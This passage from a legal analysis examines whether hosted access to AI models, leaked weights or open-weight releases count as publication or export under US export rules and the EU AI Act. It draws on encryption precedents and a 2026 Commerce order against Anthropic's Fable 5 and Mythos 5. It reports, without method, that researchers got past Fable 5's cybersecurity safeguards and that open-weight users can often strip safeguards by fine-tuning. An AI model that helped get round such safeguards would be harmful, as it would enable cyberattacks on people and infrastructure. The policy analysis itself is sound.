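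Anthropic could still use the exemption as a fallback. If Commerce insists that answering a foreigner's prompt hands over the model, Anthropic can reply that, by the same reasoning, it was already handing the model to the general public before the order arrived. This is a much better argument because its weakest premise would be the government's own claim. Anthropic's list of excluded countries and the restrictions in its terms would still be obstacles. The argument would not cover Mythos 5 as a service, since the public could never sign up for it.

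Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing that Fable and its answers are informational materials. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the sanctions statute exempts such materials but the EAR have no equivalent limit, so the argument may have little force against an order based on the EAR.

### Leaked weights

Suppose an employee copies Plover's weights and posts them on a file-sharing site. Something similar happened in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. The public could then get the weights without the developer's consent.

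The EAR definition does not specify who must make the technology available. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the definition in 2015, a commenter pointed out that it did not seem to deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed in its 2016 final rule and replied that other laws and regulations address such cases. The definition can therefore be read in two ways.

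On the literal reading, Plover's weights are published, since anyone can now download them and the text doesn't require the owner's consent. The University of Nevada, Reno guidance suggests the opposite. If only a person who is free to publish information can make it public under the EAR, an employee bound by a non-disclosure agreement can't do so, and the weights stay controlled even when they are on thousands of computers around the world.

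The literal reading fits the words better. It also fits the futility argument, because a licence requirement would stop hardly anyone from getting the file. However, it rewards theft, because a foreign intelligence service could steal a model and lift the controls on it by posting it. "Technology" in the EAR means information, regardless of which copy contains it, so the leak would lift the controls on the developer's own file as well as the stolen one. The thief would still be subject to trade-secret and computer-crime laws, and anyone who had sent the file abroad before it became public would still have needed a licence. But those rules do little to restrict people who download it afterwards.

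If the employee sells the weights to one foreign company and nobody posts them, they are unpublished on either reading because the public cannot get them. Under the ITAR, stolen weights posted on a website are also unpublished, because unlimited release needs government approval, which a thief will not have.

### Downloadable weights with conditions attached

Many open-weight models have licences that restrict their use. Meta's licences for its later Llama models forbid some uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, but they let people pass the weights on. Such conditions probably do not stop the weights from counting as published under the EAR, because the definition concerns restrictions on dissemination and these conditions mostly restrict use.

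A licence that forbids passing on copies is a harder case. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the restrictions that stop something from counting as published do not include copyright protections or generic property rights in the physical medium. This must be right for books, which are published even though buyers may not print their own copies.

Programmers argued about the same point in the 1990s. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a common licence for free software, lets people pass on a program only if they also provide its source code and keep the same terms. In *Wassenaar*, a message to a mailing list, Derr (1998) objected that these conditions restrict further dissemination, so GPL software might not be in the Wassenaar "public domain". The GNU Project, which wrote the licence, disagreed, relying on the note about copyright, but warned that no lawyer had checked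 its interpretation. Its view seems better, because the GPL's conditions work through copyright.

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, because a computer produces them through an automatic process. If it does not, a developer that wants to stop people passing them on has to rely on contract, and BIS's 2016 explanation did not mention contracts. The University of Nevada, Reno guidance gives a "distribution restriction" as an example of something that prevents a person from making information public. A developer that made every downloader promise not to share the weights could therefore argue that it never published them, even with copies on tens of thousands of computers. A regulator might reasonably reject this argument, given how easily anyone could get the file from the developer.

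Some developers also make people fill in a form before downloading. If everyone who fills it in gets the file, the weights are still public, much as a journal article is still published when readers must subscribe. But if the developer chooses among applicants, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, the weights are not yet public, because only a selected group receives them.

### The EU AI Act

Making a model available can bring duties instead of an exemption under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The duties apply to companies that place a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. A company does this when it first supplies the model there "for distribution or use" in the course of business, whether or not it charges. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists several ways to do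 it, including APIs, direct downloads and physical copies. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give further examples, such as building the model into a chatbot on a website.

Heron's developer therefore places Heron on the EU market as soon as it opens its API to European customers. This follows from the word "use", which covers customers who only get answers, whereas "distribution" also covers those who get a copy to pass on. A lawyer could cite recital 97 to show that a hosted model is available in Europe, but not that its weights are available.

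Article 53 sets out four main duties for providers of these models. They have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the duties about documentation and information for other companies. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights publicly available, together with information on its architecture and use. The Act treats Heron as being on the market, but its developer cannot claim the exemption, however many people have accounts, because the model's weights are not public.

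The EU's licence conditions are stricter than anything in the EAR, so model weights can count as published under the American rules without being open source under the European ones. Under recital 102, people must be able to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the model, though the licence may require them to credit the original provider and keep comparable terms. Under recital 103, providers that charge for the model or otherwise make money from it do not get the relief, but putting a model in an open repository does not by itself count as making money. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research, bans redistribution or restricts companies above a certain number of users, as the Llama licence does at 700 million.

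Even a fully open release leaves some duties in place. According to Recital 104, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on or how the developer handled copyright, so the duties on those subjects remain. The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. This exclusion addresses a worry raised in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) about advanced open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

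Wide access can count against a developer. When the Commission decides whether a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, it considers the model's reach, among other factors. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Under an American exemption for what the public already has, a developer would cite such a number as a reason for lighter treatment.

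These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments as part of its Digital Omnibus package, mainly to delay deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the open-source exemption in Article 53.

### Software licences

A similar problem arose for free-software licences when companies began to run free programs on their own servers instead of handing out copies. The GPL requires anyone who passes on a program to provide the source code. Version 3, from 2007, calls passing on a program "conveying" and excludes use over a network "with no transfer of a copy". A company can therefore modify a GPL program and sell millions of people access to it over the internet without releasing the source code of its changes.

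Version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which came out later the same year, requires anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the source code of the modified version. The drafters kept the definition of conveying, so network users do not count as having received a copy, and gave them a separate right to the code.

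## Mass-market sale and public source code in encryption rules

US export law also applies lighter rules to some products that companies sell widely but never publish. The main example is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A company can sell an encryption program almost anywhere while keeping its source code (the text its programmers wrote) secret. These rules are a better precedent for Heron's developer than the definition of "published" because they depend on whether ordinary buyers can get a working product, not on whether they can see how it works.

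### Why encryption had separate rules

For years the US government controlled commercial encryption as a munition. In December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved it to the Commerce Control List. (The bureau became BIS in 2002.)

Encryption software, however, did not get the usual exemption for published software and stayed under the EAR even if anyone could download it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) explains, following a 1996 presidential order, that the government controlled this software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", not for anything a reader might learn from it. The licensing rules therefore treated a program like a piece of hardware. People who want to judge AI models by their capabilities start from much the same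 idea.

Some of the early relief depended on the buyer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) eased exports to the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, insurance companies, health and medical organisations, and online merchants. An insurer could get a product more easily than a car maker could, even if both wanted it for the same purpose.

### Retail products

The January 2000 rule replaced most of these distinctions. After a technical review by the government, a company could export encryption products of any strength to private customers in all but a few countries. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, unless the bureau had classified the product as "retail".

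To count as retail, a product had to be generally available to the public in at least one of three ways. Shops independent of the manufacturer could sell it in physical form, the maker could design it specifically for individual consumers, or the seller could offer it in large volume and without restriction by mail, telephone or online. It also had to meet four conditions:

- the user could not easily change its cryptographic functions;
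- the user did not need substantial support to install and use it;
- the supplier had not customised its cryptographic functions for the customer;
- it was not network infrastructure, such as a high-end router.

Programs that people downloaded free and anonymously could qualify, and so could ordinary operating systems. None of the conditions required the maker to publish the source code.

The first condition was there because, if users could easily replace the encryption method with a stronger one, they could end up using a product the government had not reviewed. Companies therefore had to explain how they had written the program to prevent this. The second condition excluded products that came with a service contract or similar help, though help-desk calls were allowed. A supplier that has to send engineers to every customer knows who its customers are and can turn one away, whereas the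 maker of a boxed program may never learn who bought it.

One clause came close to a capability test. It also counted encryption products and "network-based applications" as retail if they were functionally equivalent to products already classified as retail. A company with a specialised program and only a few customers could argue that its program did only what a retail program already did. Plover's developer makes the same kind of argument about its weights. But the encryption company had to compare its program with a retail product, which buyers usually took home, whereas Plover's developer relies on Heron, which nobody outside the company has a copy of.

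In October 2000, a further rule from the Department of Commerce (2000) changed the wording from "sold in large volume" to "are sold or will be sold" in large volume. A product could then qualify as retail before anyone had bought it. Retail status therefore depended partly on how the company planned to sell the product, and did not prove that the public already had it.

### The Cryptography Note

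The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement had meanwhile agreed on a similar exemption for mass-market products, known as the Cryptography Note. The January 2000 rule added it to the US control list. It exempted a product from the main encryption controls if it met all of these conditions:

- the public could generally get it because sellers offered it without restriction, from stock, at retail selling points, whether over the counter, by mail, by telephone or electronically;
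- the user could not easily change its cryptographic functions;
- the supplier had designed it for users to install without further substantial support;
- its key was no longer than 64 bits, for the common kind of encryption that uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data;
- the supplier would give the authorities details of the product on request.

Wide sale alone did not bring a program under the note, because the note also limited key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values (2⁶⁴), and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ (2¹²⁸). A program with 128-bit keys could be on sale in every computer shop and still fall outside the note. It might qualify as retail under the separate US category, which had no limit on key length, but it would stay on the main encryption list.

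The Wassenaar countries later dropped the limit, so the strength of a product's encryption no longer decided whether its wide sale counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) made the same change in US law, though companies still had to submit stronger products for a 30-day review.

### Public source code

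The January 2000 rule also created a route for source code, partly to take account of open-source software development. A programmer could post encryption source code online for anyone to download, without a review, if they sent the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time of export and had no express agreement requiring others to pay a fee or royalty for selling products made with it. Copyright alone did not count as such an agreement. A separate provision let people export public source code that did carry a royalty, also after notifying the government. BIS merged the two provisions in 2002.

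Programmers could not knowingly send the code to Iran or six other countries. But posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there, and programmers did not have to screen downloads. By contrast, companies offering some non-retail encryption products online had to check for foreign government internet addresses and make each customer confirm that the product was not for government use.

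A retail product qualified only if users could not easily change its encryption. Public source code was allowed even though anyone who downloaded it could read it, rewrite the encryption and pass on the result. The government thus accepted wide distribution of a fixed function in retail products, but with public source code it gave up control over both the function and its inner workings.

### The rules since 2010

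The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the review of less sensitive products with registration and an annual report in which companies classified their own products. *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) then removed many free programs from the EAR once a company had properly classified them as mass-market and made them publicly available, even if their source code was secret. BIS reasoned that because such a program was "available for download by any end user without restriction", keeping it under the EAR had no effect on export control policy.

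In September 2016, BIS moved public source code outside the EAR as well, if the publisher had notified the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended most of these notices, keeping them only for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published. The 2021 rule also ended the annual reports for most mass-market products, though not for some components. BIS expected the changes to cut notices about public encryption software by 80 per cent and annual reports by 60 per cent.

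Paid mass-market products generally remain under the EAR, but companies can export them to most countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers price and quantity sold, among other things, in deciding whether a product qualifies as mass-market, and it accepts some products sold only to businesses. The bureau's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025, no longer has a separate retail category but keeps some of its conditions, including stricter terms for products whose encryption the user can easily change.

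These rules count against treating Heron's weights as public because they treat mass-market sale and publication as separate steps. A company may sell a million copies of an encryption program and still have to make it publicly available before it stops being subject to the EAR. BIS's guidance gives free apps and free downloads as the usual examples of publicly available software. If selling a million copies does not automatically publish a program, selling access to a model without giving anyone a copy is even less likely to publish the model.

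Second, the exemption covers the version the public gets. The 2011 rule exempted compiled programs (the form that computers run) but explicitly excluded controlled source code. The current rules still have special terms for non-public source code. A company that can give its program to anyone in the world may therefore still need to submit a classification request before sending the source code to a contractor abroad.

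The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* warns that a product does not become publicly available just because it contains public source code. By the same reasoning, if a company altered somebody else's open weights, hosted the resulting model and kept the altered weights secret, the altered version would not be publicly available.

The current rules also set tighter terms for some products because of what they can do. Encryption software that can attack or disrupt networks needs a classification request, and exporters generally need a licence to send it to foreign governments outside a list of favoured countries. The provisions that move products into the mass-market class do not mention this kind of software. Heron can break into the control software of waterworks, so a regulator who borrowed from the encryption rules might well start with these terms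 and give less weight to the number of Heron's customers.

### Encryption as a service

The closest precedent for hosted access concerns companies that used encryption products to serve other people. In 2000, an internet or telephone company could use American encryption equipment to protect its customers' messages without giving the customers the equipment or its software. The January rule dealt with this directly:

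- A provider could get retail products and use them to offer any service to anyone, including governments.
- It could also use non-retail products for its own purposes and to serve the general public.
- It needed a licence to use a non-retail product for services specific to a government, such as a private network for a ministry.

Suppose a Brazilian internet company bought a powerful American encryption system that did not count as retail. The company could use the system to protect the email of a million households without a further licence, but it needed one to run a private network for Brazil's finance ministry. Serving a million households did not make the system a retail product. To count as retail, the system had to meet the retail conditions itself or match the functions of a retail product.

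This precedent supports answering no to question A, whether serving a model to anyone who signs up makes its weights public. Letting the public use a service that ran on a product did not make the product available in the legal sense. But officials could still regulate a service according to who its customers were. The same product, on the same machines, needed a licence for one group of users and not for another, so the precedent does not support the idea that hosted access must always be free of control.

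The government soon relaxed these limits. In October 2000, it let providers use non-retail products to serve the governments of 23 countries, including all EU members at the time. In 2002, BIS stated that the EAR imposed no additional restrictions on internet and telephone companies, although exports of network infrastructure to governments outside the 23 countries still needed a licence. The current exception for encryption products does not authorise "provision of any service" in countries under the strictest US controls.

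However, the precedent has a gap because these provisions governed what a provider could do with a product it had obtained from an exporter. Heron's developer made its model and runs it on its own servers, so foreign customers can use it without the developer first exporting anything to a provider. BIS has dealt with hosted software that users do not download in separate opinions, including one from November 2014 that DeButts (2014) summarises.

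### Comparing four kinds of access

The table compares what users can do with each kind of access and what control the supplier keeps.

| | Retail program | Public source code | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user get a copy? | Yes, of the working program | Yes, of the source code | No, only of the answers | Yes, of the weights |
| Can the user change it? | Not the encryption, or not easily | Yes | Only in ways the provider offers | Yes, by fine-tuning |
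| Can the supplier watch the user? | Usually not | No | Yes, within limits set by its terms | No, unless it also hosts the model for that user |
| Can the supplier cut the user off? | Usually not after the sale | No | Yes | No |

The entries for retail programs describe the boxed software and simple downloads of 2000. Many programs now connect to the maker's servers and stop working if a subscription lapses, which makes them more like hosted models.

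A hosted model meets several of the retail conditions. Heron's customers all get the same model, cannot alter its weights, and can start using it without help. Its developer may have to exclude customers in embargoed countries, but so did the makers of retail encryption products, so exclusions required by law cannot have stopped a product from counting as sold "without restriction". It is less clear whether a company could also exclude countries by choice, as Anthropic and OpenAI exclude China, and still meet that condition.

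The analogy fails because API customers never possess the model. Someone who bought an encryption program in 2001 could keep using it after the maker went bankrupt, and a new US export control could stop later sales but not remove copies already sold. That made controlling widely sold programs fairly pointless, and BIS relied on similar reasoning for free downloads in 2011. An order to shut Heron's API, by contrast, would take the model away from every customer at once.

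A model's weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code, because the computer needs them to do the job but a programmer can't read them as they would source code. The training code and data are closer to the source. Heron's developer might raise this as an objection, but it makes the developer's position worse, because retail buyers took home the compiled program and Heron's customers never get the weights.

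The retail precedent is more useful for question C, which is whether one hosted service is a reason to leave another uncontrolled. If a regulator treated hosted access as a mass-market product, the lighter treatment would apply to API access to Heron, which is what its developer sells. Teal's developer could then ask for the same treatment if it planned to offer an equivalent service on the same open terms. The developer might qualify before its first sale, as an encryption company could after October 2000. But neither company could use that status to send its weights abroad.

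Neither the mass-market route nor the public source code route fits downloadable weights well. People can copy and change weights as they can source code, but can't read them in the same way. Although weights run like a compiled program, users can fine-tune them and often undo their safeguards. If a regulator counted those safeguards among the functions that a user must not be able to change easily, most open-weight models would fail the mass-market conditions. The 2011 exemption might not help them either, because it covered only free programs that already qualified as mass-market or had public source code.

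Open weights avoid this problem under the current EAR because the general exemption for published technology and software has no condition about what users can change. If BIS based AI rules on its mass-market encryption rules, a hosted model whose filters users could not easily bypass might qualify for lighter treatment more readily than the same model offered as a free download.

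## Whether using a hosted model transfers it

Teal's developer wants to let customers everywhere use its model. If answering a foreigner's question exports nothing, the developer needs no licence under the EAR to do so and never has to show that the public already has the capability. BIS's published opinions had long suggested that it exports nothing. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which makes sense only if using a hosted model can count as exporting it.

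### Export, deemed export and release

The simplest kind of export is sending or taking an item out of the United States, whether in a crate or by email. A release to a foreign person inside the country, such as the Ohio engineer's demonstration to a foreign colleague, is called a *deemed export*. The EAR treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

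A *release* has to convey the technology or source code. Under the definitions BIS revised in 2016, inspecting an item counts only if it reveals one or the other. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly may not be enough, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. A foreign visitor who studies a machine tool's drawings learns something about how to build it, but one who only walks past the machine probably doesn't. Explaining the design aloud or in an email is also a release.

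The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program. A company in Ohio can therefore hand a foreign engineer a compiled program on a memory stick without making a deemed export. Mailing the stick to the engineer's home country would be an ordinary export.

Using a hosted model is therefore hard to describe as an export of the model. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so nobody sends them abroad. If the weights are technology, as BIS classified them in January 2025, a user who sees only the model's answers has not inspected them. If they are software, they resemble object code more than source code, and giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

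### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS had answered questions about remote use three times before 2026, in advisory opinions that each replied to one enquirer.

The first enquirer wrote in October 2008 about companies that rent out computing power. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) describes customers who store data on the provider's machines or run set programs there on their own data. BIS concluded that providing computational capacity is a service, not an export, as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology. If controlled data crosses a border, the customer who put it on the system is the exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that this placed the burden of compliance on the user.

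The second opinion, from early 2011, concerned the provider's own foreign IT administrators, who may come across customers' controlled technology while maintaining a cloud system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains that BIS did not require the provider to get deemed-export licences for these administrators because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the logic of the first opinion odd and said the second had not settled matters either.

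The November 2014 opinion concerns the case closest to a hosted model. Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) describes an online shop whose customers use all of an application's features in the cloud without downloading it. The enquirer asked whether the 2009 opinion covered this arrangement. According to DeButts' summary, BIS replied that letting people use export-controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to them.

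In 2009 the provider supplied the machines and the customers supplied the data. In 2014 the vendor also supplied the software, just as Heron's developer supplies Heron. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's position was that such services involved no export if foreign users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

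That last condition matters more for a language model than for most programs because a model's answers might contain controlled technology, such as instructions for building a missile guidance system. The 2014 opinion covers the use of the software, but providing such an answer could still be an export of the technology in it.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to show the government new models before release. The order explicitly did not create mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

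At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export of either model, any re-export from one foreign country to another, and any transfer within a foreign country. This applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

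Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first making a rule for the whole industry. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS sent them to the chip maker Nvidia as recently as 2025, about exports of some of its products to China.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it:

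- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

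The second ground is a poor match for a ban on every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

Two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask about the legal basis and the technical evidence, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). In the letter, which Liccardo's office also published (2026), they asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access and whether it would send similar letters to other developers.

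Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. For the next few days, foreign staff at approved organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. For Mythos at least, Commerce seems to have cared more about who the users were than about what the model could do. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

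On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls. The withdrawal letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

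Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes continuing talks with the government about expanding that set.

### The two sides' cases

Rozenshtein sets out the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it. A partner that both the government and Anthropic trusted had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. By his account, the government issued the export order as a last resort.

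Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said no tester had discovered a general way past the safeguards. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, every developer would have to stop releasing new ones. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

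Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. Their assessment supports Anthropic's account of Fable, although the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

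None of this settles whether foreigners' use of Fable was an export, because that doesn't depend on how dangerous Fable is. A company can provide a dangerous service without exporting anything.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing on 14 July. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), describes BIS's task as protecting the country's critical technology and supply chains. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked whether the order had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the call, but said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models.

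Other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. The four House members had suggested otherwise in June, at least for a general control on AI models, by referring to an interagency process that section 4817(b) requires. Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the June executive order, which makes the voluntary arrangement look less optional.

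Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across government. Some senators were still dissatisfied in August. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that Commerce might have had real security concerns but warned that opaque and unpredictable decisions can do wider harm.

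Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop Commerce from enforcing it, arguing in part that the order went beyond the powers Congress had given the department. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and it is unclear how the case ended. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer exists, but Legion could answer that Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose this one.

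### Weights, answers and access

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, the dangerous content the models can produce, and any use of the running models.

Export law fits the weights best, but a control on them does not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It affects Anthropic's foreign employees, because giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

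Users do receive the model's answers. An answer containing information necessary to build controlled equipment for cyberattacks might count as technology, and the provider would clearly have released it.

However, the June letter did not make this argument. The Harvard essay points out that the letter named the two models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. An answer nobody has asked for yet is also, at most, potential access. Mayer Brown adds that the EAR's definition of technology uses "required" where the 2018 Act uses "necessary". If the models themselves are the controlled technology, Commerce still has to name something they are required for.

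Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, on the ground that Fable's filters were not good enough to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. This precaution was easier to justify if the filters often failed, because if they worked, the order stopped millions of people from getting help with spreadsheets and essays to prevent very few controlled exports, or none. But even if the filters often failed, Commerce would have been controlling the models to prevent exports of their answers.

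Mayer Brown interprets the letter as treating remote access itself as a release, which contradicts BIS's three opinions. Those opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June, and companies had relied on them for years. BIS can change its position, but a secret letter to one company is a strange way to notify an industry.

The Harvard essay considers defenses Commerce might offer for the change, including that access to Fable may amount to handing over the model if users can train a similar one on its answers (distillation). The essay responds that the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though programmers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The possibility of reconstruction alone is therefore not enough for a release.

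This comparison works well for a foreign student using Fable in Boston, but less well for a user in Berlin, because sending object code abroad is an export even though showing it to a foreigner in Boston is not. For the user in Berlin, Anthropic would have to rely on the cloud opinions and the fact that the weights never left its servers.

The legal grounds in the letter still depend on there being an export. As Mayer Brown describes section 744.22(b), it lets BIS require a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers of items subject to the EAR. BIS can use it to restrict an export that would otherwise need no licence. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before its text was public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face but doubted that remote use is an export. That doubt seems justified under the current regulations, because a foreign user of a hosted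 model receives answers, some of which may be controlled, but not the model.

The government has other ways to restrict a service. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia cover some "cloud-based services" directly, under a different statute, so the government doesn't have to show that software was exported to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce probably cannot use this approach, because its powers come from the export-control statute. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Every developer would then know which models worried the government, though the control would not by itself make remote use an export.

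### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, five months before the order. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS a power it now lacks, to regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown described the bill as still pending on 30 June, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since.

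Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, since the House was unlikely to vote to grant a power BIS already had. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The cloud opinions are better evidence because BIS wrote them about its own regulations.

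If the bill became law, the definition of "published" would matter much more to companies that host models. The new power would probably not apply to an American company that hosted someone else's open-weight model unchanged, because the EAR does not cover published weights. It could apply to Heron and Teal, whose weights are secret. Heron's developer would then have a stronger motive to make the subscription argument, though the bill would not improve the argument.

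### The November 2026 rule on chips

The rule on advanced chips that BIS issued in November addresses a different kind of remote use, renting computing power abroad. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers. The rule counts companies based in China and the other places it lists, and also companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly:

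12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If data centres are networked to work as one, they count together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot stay under it by splitting a customer's work between them. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them on a significant scale have 90 days to get a licence.

Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the position BIS took in its cloud opinions without overturning it. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. BIS instead applies the licence requirement to the chips, which do cross borders or change use, and makes it depend on who will use them remotely. BIS therefore does not have to decide what a remote user receives.

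According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the rule does not require a licence to let a foreigner use a model, so it does not affect a customer in Lagos who sends questions to Heron in Ohio. The rule also formally repealed the January 2025 control on model weights.

The rule could still affect hosted models indirectly. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia runs a model on American chips for a large Chinese company, and answering the company's requests uses a thousand of them. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and BIS thought it necessary to exempt the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media use. Running a finished model for a customer might therefore count. But the licence would be for the chips, and the need for it would depend on the amount of computing, regardless of what the model could do.

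### If access is a release, is it also publication?

Anthropic's fallback defence, that the order's own reasoning would make Fable 5 public, is an argument from symmetry. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Letting someone use a hosted model makes the model's technology available to that person.
2. Anthropic let anyone who signed up use Fable 5.
3. So Anthropic made Fable 5's technology available to the public.
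4. Technology that is available to the public is published, and the EAR do not control it.

Commerce can't defend the order without the first step, and Kessler came close to taking it when describing foreign access to a hosted service as "dissemination of the model".

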